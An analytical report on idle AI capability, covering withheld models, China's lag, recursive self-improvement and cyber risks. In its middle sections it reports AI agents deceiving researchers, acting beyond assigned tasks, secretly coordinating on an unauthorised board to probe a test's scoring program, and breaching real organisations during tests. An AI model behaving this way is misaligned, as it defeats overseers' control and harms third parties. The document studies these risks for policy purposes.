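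In economic models that ignore these delays, the optimal expansion can be unrealistically fast. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, includes extra costs for expanding computing hardware quickly, but its optimal plan was still to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. Epoch AI calls this result dubious in its analysis of waiting times.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the waits could turn out shorter. xAI completed the first phase of Colossus, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years. A government that treated AI as a wartime project could probably speed up construction elsewhere, and each tenfold increase might add only four months. The slower growth in chip sales since 2023 is only weak evidence that waits are lengthening, because 2023 was an exceptional year in which buyers rushed to get the new H100.

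Long construction times reduce the danger of a jump when a pause ends, because laboratories can immediately use only the hardware that already exists, and more takes years to build. But they also increase the danger, because construction that began before the pause continues unless somebody cancels it. A large data centre that is two years from completion when a three-year pause begins will open before the pause ends, adding to the idle hardware even if nobody orders a chip during the pause. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to stop construction as well as training.

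### Unused abilities on busy chips

About 22 per cent of American firms used AI in July 2026, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. These figures come from the broader of two Census Bureau questions, which covers any business function and not just the production of goods and services. More than three-quarters of firms were therefore not using models that were already on sale.

The Census figure doesn't imply that three-quarters of the chips were idle, because chips can serve other customers when a particular firm hasn't adopted AI, and the heaviest users can absorb almost any amount of computing power. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. The Census figure also counts a firm that uses AI occasionally the same as one that runs hundreds of agents, so it can't show how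 much of models' capability goes unused.

OpenAI calls this gap in use the "capability overhang". Adding chips may not narrow it, but closing it would leave fewer chips idle, because every new user needs some computing power. OpenAI makes money from that use, so it has a commercial reason to want the gap closed, whatever the effect on safety.

The shortage accounts for part of the gap. Newman pays Anthropic and OpenAI $200 a month each for full access to their tools, and some engineers spend hundreds of dollars a day on agents. Firms that can't afford this leave the models' abilities unused, even if they know what those abilities are.

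Scarce chips also limit how suddenly firms could put idle AI capability to use. If all American firms used AI as intensively as the 22 per cent that use it now, their demand would be about 4.5 times as large. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the past year, nearly twice as much as raw computing power. A year of growth at that rate could supply the new users if existing users wanted no more capacity, but at the moment they want much more. If their demand levelled off while chipmakers kept expanding, spare hardware would build up, and a new tool that made AI easier to use could then spread through the remaining firms much faster than it could today.

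## Whether unreleased models are idle

During a chip shortage, a developer that withholds a new model from customers often still chooses to spend computing power on running it, for testing or for its own work.

### Four states of a trained model

A stored model is a file on a disk, with no copies running. A model is under test when its developer or outside evaluators run it to learn what it can do and how it behaves. It is in internal use when the developer's staff use it for work such as writing code. It is released when customers or the public can use it. Only a stored model is completely idle. A model can be in several of the other states at once, because different people can run different copies.

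OpenAI used an unreleased model to produce the 722 mathematical manuscripts it published in October 2026 (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in August that an Anthropic model called Metis had finished training in February and was still unreleased, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*. He added that the leading laboratories were using their newest models internally to improve the next ones.

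OpenAI was testing GPT-6.1 Astra when it cancelled the model's planned October release. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI could still run the model internally after cancelling the release.

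Some releases reach only a few people. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely in September but reserved its strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

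A developer can also reverse a release. On 12 June the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by cutting off everyone's access, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. It could do this because the model ran on servers it controlled. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the developer can't withdraw the model.

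| State | Who runs the model | How it could do harm | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Nobody | Somebody steals it or starts running it | Possibly GPT-6.1 Astra after its cancellation |
| Under test | Developer and evaluators | It acts outside the test | GPT-6.1 Astra before its cancellation |
| Internal use | Developer's staff | Staff misuse it, or it helps them build a more dangerous model | The model behind the 722 manuscripts |
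| Released to a few | Selected outsiders | They misuse it or give others access | Claude Mythos Preview; Astra's strongest cyber functions |
| Released widely | Customers | Many people can misuse it | The public version of GPT-6 Astra |

### Harm during tests

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers had probably been its own AI agents, which it was testing for hacking ability. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the attack.

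METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents took part in the test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

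On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

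None of these attacks began with a customer's request. The agents needed only computing power, a task and some connection to the outside world, and a test can provide all three. A test of hacking ability may even be more dangerous than ordinary use in one respect, because the task is to break into something and testers sometimes remove the filters that apply to customers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model successfully attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The environment was simulated, so nobody was harmed.

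Wide release adds other risks, since far more people can direct the model and some of them will want to do damage. The incidents therefore don't show that a model under test is as dangerous as a released one. But a government that counted only released models would have missed the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's rules treat development as a source of danger. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. The rules require safeguards while OpenAI develops such a model, whether or not it intends to release the model. They also call for a halt to further development until OpenAI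 has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

### Time for defenders and testers

The main reason to withhold a model is to prepare for others having one like it. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between a leading developer's discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to many others. During this period the developer can warn governments and help build defences. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws can find them for the software's owners before attackers have a similar model.

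A model helps defenders only if somebody runs it, reports the flaws it finds and gets the owners to repair them. Suppose selected users of a withheld model find 1,000 flaws, and the owners can repair 100 a month. If attackers get an equally good model after seven months, 300 of the flaws will still be unrepaired. If more defenders had the model, they would find more flaws, but the owners might not repair them any faster.

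In some fields, even a large lead in AI capability may not be enough for a good defence. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of AI models that predict how proteins behave. Even a very capable one may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker model. Withholding such a model can still delay the danger, but governments may also have to restrict access to the computing power others would need to train one.

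Testing is the other reason to wait. OpenAI announced in late September that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI monitors the new model more widely and filters dangerous requests more strictly. Those measures limit what customers can do with the model, but they are not evidence that it follows instructions more reliably than the one OpenAI cancelled. The delay did little to slow the spread of powerful models. GPT-6.2 Astra reached ordinary subscribers within about seven weeks of that announcement, and it was OpenAI's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development.

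### Surprise, theft and power

The public can't prepare for a model it doesn't know about. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), says in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that America's lead may be growing because its companies have many unreleased models. Patel says the gap between public and internal models is growing. Neither works at an American laboratory, so these are informed guesses.

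Delaying releases doesn't necessarily cause a sudden jump in the capability available to customers. If a developer finishes a new model every three months and waits six months before releasing each one, customers still get a new model every three months, and the improvements are no larger than they would be without the delay. A jump happens if the developer skips releases or abandons the delay. In this example, the developer always has two finished models waiting, and if it releases both in response to a rival's launch, customers get six months of progress at once.

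Withholding a model from customers also doesn't protect it from theft. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, governments or major terrorist groups could try to steal the weights of highly capable models. If the chance of theft were 1 per cent a month, it would reach almost 8 per cent over eight months. The risk would be the same if the developer had released the model through its own servers, because the weights would still be secret. But if the stolen model were unreleased, most potential victims would have no experience of the abilities the thief had acquired.

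Withholding a model also gives power to whoever still has access. In trading, for instance, a small advantage can bring very large rewards, so a developer could profit from keeping its best model to itself. Governments gain power too. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes how the hacking abilities of Mythos led the White House to create a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" for the most advanced models. Officials who decide which companies may use a model can favour their allies, and they may exclude the companies whose networks most need protecting.

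Fewer users also means fewer people looking for faults. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer that doesn't test rigorously may miss dangerous abilities that become apparent only after wide release. Selected outside testers can find some of these but won't try everything that millions of users would. Mathematicians can check OpenAI's published proofs, but they can't learn from the manuscripts how often the model failed or give it problems of their own.

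### What a delay costs the developer

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objects to release delays on financial grounds. In a passage that Willison reproduced in June, Ball wrote that developers earn back a significant fraction of a model's training cost in its first few months on sale. Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink, so "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window". NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Ball has since joined OpenAI, which would benefit from faster releases.

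Ball's point is consistent with Anthropic's accounts, in which models no more than six months old bring in more than 80 per cent of revenue. Suppose a new model is ready for sale, and a competitor will match it in seven months. Until then, it can earn $500 million a month above its running costs. The developer earns $3.5 billion if it releases the model immediately, but $2.5 billion if it waits two months and the competitor is no later.

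Ball also argued that nobody spends $100 billion on data centres to serve the hundred or so companies that a government might approve. People who fear AI development more than idle capability could see this as an advantage of limited releases, because less revenue would mean fewer chips for training the next model.

But customers who can't rely on access to an American model can use a Chinese one. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, used American and Chinese models about equally in May. In June their use of American models rose by two-thirds and their use of Chinese models tripled, raising the Chinese share to about 64 per cent. The article attributes some of the shift to the American government's unpredictable decisions about access. Price must matter as well, because DeepSeek's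 best model cost about $0.04 per task in one set of tests, compared with $2.75 for Fable.

Many of these Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights and run them without the developer's permission. Restricting American models could therefore encourage people to use models that nobody can monitor or switch off.

### How long a capability stays scarce

Other developers can eventually train a similar model themselves, even if the leader shares nothing. Pilz and colleagues express this in two steps. An investment of i dollars buys a certain amount of compute, f_h(i), and the available algorithms turn that compute into a model with performance p:

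p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given investment also buys better performance each year, so the leading developers move ahead (the performance effect).

In one example, a large company is the first to develop a dangerous ability. Later a smaller company can afford to train a model with the same ability, and eventually an individual can too. By then the large company has a much better model, which it could use for defence.

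The large company's advantage shrinks if performance at a task has a ceiling. Early programs for recognising handwritten digits were more than 99 per cent accurate, so later ones could hardly improve on them and cheaper programs caught up. If further progress stops making a model more useful for defence, being ahead no longer helps the defenders.

According to the paper's figures, the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the compute needed for one image-recognition task halved every nine months. Together these rates cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would need roughly 22 months to match the leader's current model, compared with 27 in Carlsmith's calculation, which counted only better algorithms. The rates come from research on older AI systems, mostly for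 images, so they may not hold for today's models.

In practice, the closest competitors catch up in much less than 22 months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, and has estimated that open models lag by about four months. According to NDTV, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models from China trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. These competitors spend heavily on training and learn from the leaders, while the 22-month figure is based on a fixed budget and no copying.

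The lag also depends on the test. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on tests with published questions but eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks their developers may be tailoring the models to the published tests, possibly without meaning to. An open model that matches a withheld one on public tests may therefore still be less able to do damage.

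These figures all measure the age of the American models that Chinese developers have just matched. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the followers will need to match today's best model. Anyone deciding whether to withhold a model needs the forward-looking figure. Suppose a follower is 8.75 points behind on Epoch AI's index, which is seven months of progress at the leaders' usual rate of 15 points a year. The follower will need seven months to reach the leader's present level if it also improves by 15 points a year, but ten and a half months at 10 points a year and about five at 20.

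Just learning that something is possible can help other developers achieve it sooner. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited information. A developer that withholds a model but advertises its results may therefore encourage competitors to try to match them.

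The leader itself can also make an ability cheaper to use. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity on 1 September. By 27 October, it had released GPT-6.1 Terra to all its subscribers, with safeguards. Terra is also at the Critical level and costs a tenth as much as Astra per token. The lower price is for using the model, so it doesn't mean that a small company could train one like it.

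### If American companies waited longer

Much of the debate about withholding models concerns China, and many people fear that Chinese companies will overtake American ones if the American companies slow down. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis reaches a different conclusion because it estimates how much Chinese developers learn from American models.

ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind the United States in AI, mainly on the basis of Epoch AI's average. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models internal for months, so ChinaTalk estimates that the true gap is about two months longer than its headline figure.

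ChinaTalk bases its estimate of how far Chinese laboratories would lag without help from American models on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP). The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. From the historical relationship between compute and ability, IFP estimates that this advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. That is plausible. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, effective compute grows about elevenfold a year, and a 16-fold advantage amounts to a lead of nearly 14 months.

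IFP estimates that distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers, shortens Chinese developers' lag by about 6.5 months. The evidence is scarce and includes DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model. In one DeepSeek experiment, described in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small model learned from 800,000 examples produced by the company's most powerful model, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Adding IFP's 6.5 months to the present lag gives ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the leaders.

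ChinaTalk suspects that 6.5 months is too low because distillation is only one way for Chinese developers to follow American companies. They can also wait for specialised training data to get cheaper, copy techniques that those companies have already proved, or steal secrets. The article calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader.

If Chinese companies depend on drafting, a longer wait before American releases also slows them down. Suppose an American company normally releases a model two months after finishing it, and a Chinese company matches it seven months later, in month 9. If the American company waits an extra six months, its release moves to month 8. The table gives three possibilities for when the match then happens. The middle one assumes that it slips by three months, half of the extra wait.

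| How the Chinese company progresses | When it matches the model | How long the American model is on sale before then |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely through its own work | Month 9 | 1 month |
| Half through its own work | Month 12 | 4 months |
| Only by learning from American releases | Month 15 | 7 months |

In the first case, Ball is right that the delay is expensive, because the American company loses six of its seven months without a Chinese equal. Defenders get no extra time before a Chinese equivalent appears, although customers can't misuse the American model during the delay. In the last case, the company earns its money later but still has seven months without a Chinese equal, and defenders gain six months. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it, which is closest to the last case.

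Two other writers give reasons to expect less from distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled answers mostly prepare a model for reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and that this later training produces the large gains. Chinese companies could also pay human experts for similar data, though this would be slower and more expensive. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that distillation can help enormously with a skill that a company has not yet learned to train, but much less with others.

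That unevenness matters because Chinese companies seem to copy most in one of the fields that most worry governments. In February Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges in which Chinese companies had collected its models' answers, roughly 13 million of them from a campaign focused on AI coding agents. Breaking into computers largely involves writing code, so delays might slow the spread of hacking ability more than the spread of other skills.

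American companies have begun a partial test of this idea by making their released models harder to copy. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.ai is behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and that one source partly blames such safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests the overall lag could grow to nine months.

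It will be hard to tell how much of any increase is due to the defences, because new American rules that took effect on 19 November restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese developer, expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses that access entirely. It also denies that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation.

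In June, Tang predicted that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* still expected one "within months". METR had evaluated an early version of Mythos Preview in March, so Chinese developers had apparently gone about nine months without matching it. That gap is no longer than ChinaTalk's seven months plus two for internal use, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic's limits on access kept the capability scarce for longer than expected.

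## When putting capability to use becomes destabilising

Releasing a model or using it internally means it is no longer idle, but doesn't make it safe. Most uses have limited effects. A lawyer who drafts a contract with AI saves an afternoon but doesn't speed up the development of the next model. Use becomes destabilising when its effects build on themselves or come faster than people can respond. That could happen if AI does the research that produces better AI, if attackers take up new abilities before defenders are ready, or if AI replaces workers whose spending keeps other firms in business.

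### How one improvement leads to another

Suppose an AI system improves its own software by one unit, and the improved system then makes a further improvement. The gain is the ratio of each improvement to the one before. At a gain of 0.5, the improvements halve every round and the total never exceeds 2 units. At a gain of 1.2, each improvement is a fifth larger than the last, and the total grows without limit.

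| Round | Improvement at a gain of 0.5 | Total so far | Improvement at a gain of 1.2 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.44 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 1.94 | 2.07 | 7.44 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 5.16 | 25.96 |

A gain below 1 can still matter a great deal. At 0.9, the first unit eventually leads to ten units in all.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, breaks the gain into three parts:

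gain = χ × a / σ

The first part, a, is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. Some of that benefit is lost because people have to review the AI's work, test it and build it into a new model, and χ is the fraction that remains. The last part, σ, is how quickly research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, the gain is 0.75.

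A small improvement grows from one generation of models to the next when the gain is above 1, and fades when it is below 1. This threshold does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence. In the basic version of the model, more chips or more researchers speed up progress without changing the gain, so rapid progress doesn't prove that the gain has passed 1. A system that has only just passed the threshold may look much the same as before.

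The delay between an improvement and its effect on later research limits how fast the loop can run. Burtsev assumes a delay of six months. At a gain of 1.2, an improvement can then grow by at most 20 per cent every six months, or 44 per cent a year, however much research a laboratory does in that time.

Burtsev simulates several values of a. The starting and peak gains in the table follow from the paper's formula.

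| a | Gain at the start | Peak gain | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The table shows that feedback shortens the later stage much more than the earlier one. Even with a gain that never reaches 0.2, superintelligence comes about 22 years sooner than with no feedback. The dates themselves mean little, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ. Burtsev set the 24 years to match surveys of experts and chose the other values to show different kinds of behaviour. In every scenario with feedback, the gain eventually falls because research becomes extremely hard near the limits of a given approach, though a new approach could raise it again.

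Laboratories also learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have a gain of 0.7 from their own work, and each unit of improvement at one also produces 0.4 units at the other. If both improve by one unit, each gets 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next round. Together they pass the threshold, which neither would pass alone. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, laboratories that share a lot take 2.8 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, compared with 6.1 years for laboratories that share little. Withholding models and results could therefore slow the loop if it keeps rivals from building on them.

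### Estimates of today's gain

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper led by Tom Cunningham of METR, derives a very similar threshold and tries to estimate how close AI is to it. The paper measures ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports from engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, which corresponds to a gain of about 0.6.

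The 15 per cent comes from estimates of past progress. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, which is worth about seven points on the index. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year to keep up that pace. For better AI to replace the growth in people and chips, those seven points would have to triple research productivity, which means each point would have to raise it by roughly 15 per cent, continuously compounded.

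The result is sensitive to these estimates. The paper also lists a recent estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which would raise the gain from 0.6 to 1.2 if nothing else changed. But research effort may also have started to grow much faster, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort were growing sixfold a year while algorithms improved only threefold, the gain would be about 0.4. The paper therefore gives some reason to think that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but not enough to rule out that it already is. According to the paper, the effect of AI on research productivity has been rising, and the loop could become self-sustaining in the near future.

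The 9 per cent figure is the least reliable because it rests on what engineers report. Technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported roughly a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also warns that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

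AI may speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute. If AI made one of them need almost no compute, the total would fall by only about half, and improving that process further would save little more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this a "growth spurt", a burst of rapid progress that ends when the part AI has not sped up becomes the bottleneck. The burst could still be dangerous if it made models more capable than governments and safety researchers were prepared for.

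### What Anthropic's 26 per cent measures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's own research AI carries out. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. On more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude at least did large pieces under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

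IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages. Claude examined how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated they were. A model might misjudge work done by models like itself. But the rise since February is large enough to be hard to dismiss, unless the ratings became much more generous in those six months.

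Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of researchers' time and now take none. The work that filled the other 74 per cent would take as long as before, so research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up could be larger if Claude also helps with other tasks or does things that people never had time for, and smaller if people spend much of the saved time checking its work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In Burtsev's terms, this bottleneck lowers χ.

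*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes other indicators, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. Chan and colleagues also ask whether automation speeds up dangerous abilities more than safety work, and whether people can still oversee research at the faster pace. Anthropic's figures are only weak evidence on the first question. About 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety in a sample week in July, but safety research often needs less compute than training does.

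METR had access to much more of Anthropic's data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing this evidence could help competitors. Much of it had several plausible interpretations anyway. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders therefore have reason to watch the loop closely, but few public numbers to help them do it.

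### Whether a shortage of chips would slow the loop

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training that didn't go directly into a product. A million automated researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for results.

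Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a standard formula from economics:

speed = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the compute for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, both relative to today. The parameter ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, extra labour helps less and less, and research can never exceed a certain speed unless K grows too. The table applies the formula with today's compute (K = 1).

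| Research labour | Speed if ρ is −0.4 | Speed if ρ is −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 times today's | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 times | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 times | 24 times |
| No limit | 5.7 times | 32 times |

A value of −0.4 is typical of American manufacturing. If it also applied to AI research, software could never improve more than about six times as fast as today without more chips. Forethought thinks this limit is too low, because making researchers smarter and quicker is different from adding workers to a factory. Researchers can also reorganise their work around whatever they have most of, and AIs that think fast might do so in days or weeks.

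Forethought's best argument is that compute matters only because it lets laboratories run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so laboratories can run fewer experiments close to that size than they could ten years ago, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. This counts against the objection that only experiments close to that size are really useful.

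Forethought also considers a maximum speed below ten times today's implausible, based partly on conversations with AI researchers. It thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case chips would not hold back the early stages but might hold back later ones. It puts the chance of a software explosion despite these bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent, defining an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. The wide range reflects the nature of the analysis, which Forethought describes as a rough research note.

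Chips also limit which improvements anyone can run. Burtsev separates the capability that exists in software from the capability that available machines can support. Headroom is the compute available when software first reaches human level, divided by the compute that software needs. In Burtsev's illustration, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and the supply of compute grows at a continuous rate of 25 per cent a year.

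In the scenario where superintelligence would follow human-level AI after 11.8 years, the supply of chips stays ahead of the software if the headroom is 8. With a headroom of 2, the supply has to grow another 50-fold, which takes nearly 16 years, so machines able to run superintelligence arrive about four years after the software. With a headroom of 0.75, even human-level AI is delayed by about 14 months.

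The supply of AI chips has recently grown much faster than in this illustration. At 3.3-fold a year, it would increase 50-fold in a little over three years. With a headroom of 2, a hardware shortage would therefore delay superintelligence in this slow scenario only if chip supply grew by less than about 40 per cent a year. A shortage could still cause a delay in Burtsev's fastest scenario, where superintelligence follows human-level AI in less than half a year.

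### Attacks that spread faster than defences

Software owners need time to fix a flaw, and their users need time to install the fix, but an attacker can use a new AI tool on the day it appears. Wide use of AI is therefore destabilising if attacks improve faster than flaws get fixed.

The UK's AISI studies this threat partly with a simulated computer network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It also estimates how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is doubling. This rate matters because defenders need time to prepare for each new level of attack. Suppose they always need eight months. If the length of attack that AI can carry out doubles every eight months, attackers can manage attacks twice as long as those the defenders have prepared for. If it doubles every four months, attackers can manage attacks four times as long.

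A simulated network can show whether a model can link many steps together, but if nobody is monitoring the network, it can't show whether the model would escape notice. Suppose each step on a real network has a 5 per cent chance of alerting somebody who stops the attack. A model that never makes a mistake would still complete all 32 steps only 19 per cent of the time. That gives a single company some protection, but an attacker who tried 100 such companies could expect to get into about 19 of them.

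A simulation also can't show how many people will use a model for attacks, how well they can help it when it gets stuck, or how much a break-in would cost the victim. Doubling times are limited too, because a task that takes an expert twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and the trend could be faster or slower on real networks than on test problems. But success in simulations still matters, since OpenAI's agents broke into a real company during a test in July.

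People who favour gradual release reply that defenders learn by facing attacks while the attackers' tools are still weak. The defenders discover which systems fail, practise their response and persuade managers to pay for repairs. Some of this is hard to learn any other way. For example, a company may not know it has an old, unprotected server until somebody attacks it.

The argument for gradual use is good if defenders can finish adapting before the next model arrives. If they need eight months and attacks become twice as capable every four months, they are always two doublings behind, even if the improvement is smooth. Gradual use then helps only if experience shortens the delay. A cloud company that can update all its machines overnight may manage this, but a hospital may not if its equipment is hard to replace.

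Developers can also help defenders learn without releasing the model to everyone. If a developer gives software owners early access and attackers get an equally good model seven months later, defenders who need eight months to prepare are only one month behind. If the length of the attacks that models can carry out doubles every four months, attackers could then carry out attacks only about a fifth longer than those the defenders had prepared for. This works only if the selected defenders repair the systems that attackers are likely to target.

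### When AI replaces the people who buy things

Workers spend most of their wages on things that other firms sell. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) asks what happens if firms replace so many workers with AI that total spending falls. A firm with weak sales might then cut costs by automating more jobs, which would be sensible for that firm but would further reduce the spending that all firms depend on.

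Chen presents the model as a stress test, not a forecast. It assumes that AI becomes more capable at a steady rate and that firms adopt it slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. In the model, people spend 85 per cent of income from labour but 15 per cent of income from capital, such as profits. AI also creates new tasks for people in the model, but each further gain in capability creates fewer.

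The outcome depends on which of these effects is strongest:

- If new tasks appear at least as fast as AI takes over old ones, labour's share of income stays steady or rises.
- If AI takes over tasks faster than that but its capability grows more slowly than a certain threshold, labour's share falls and then levels off.
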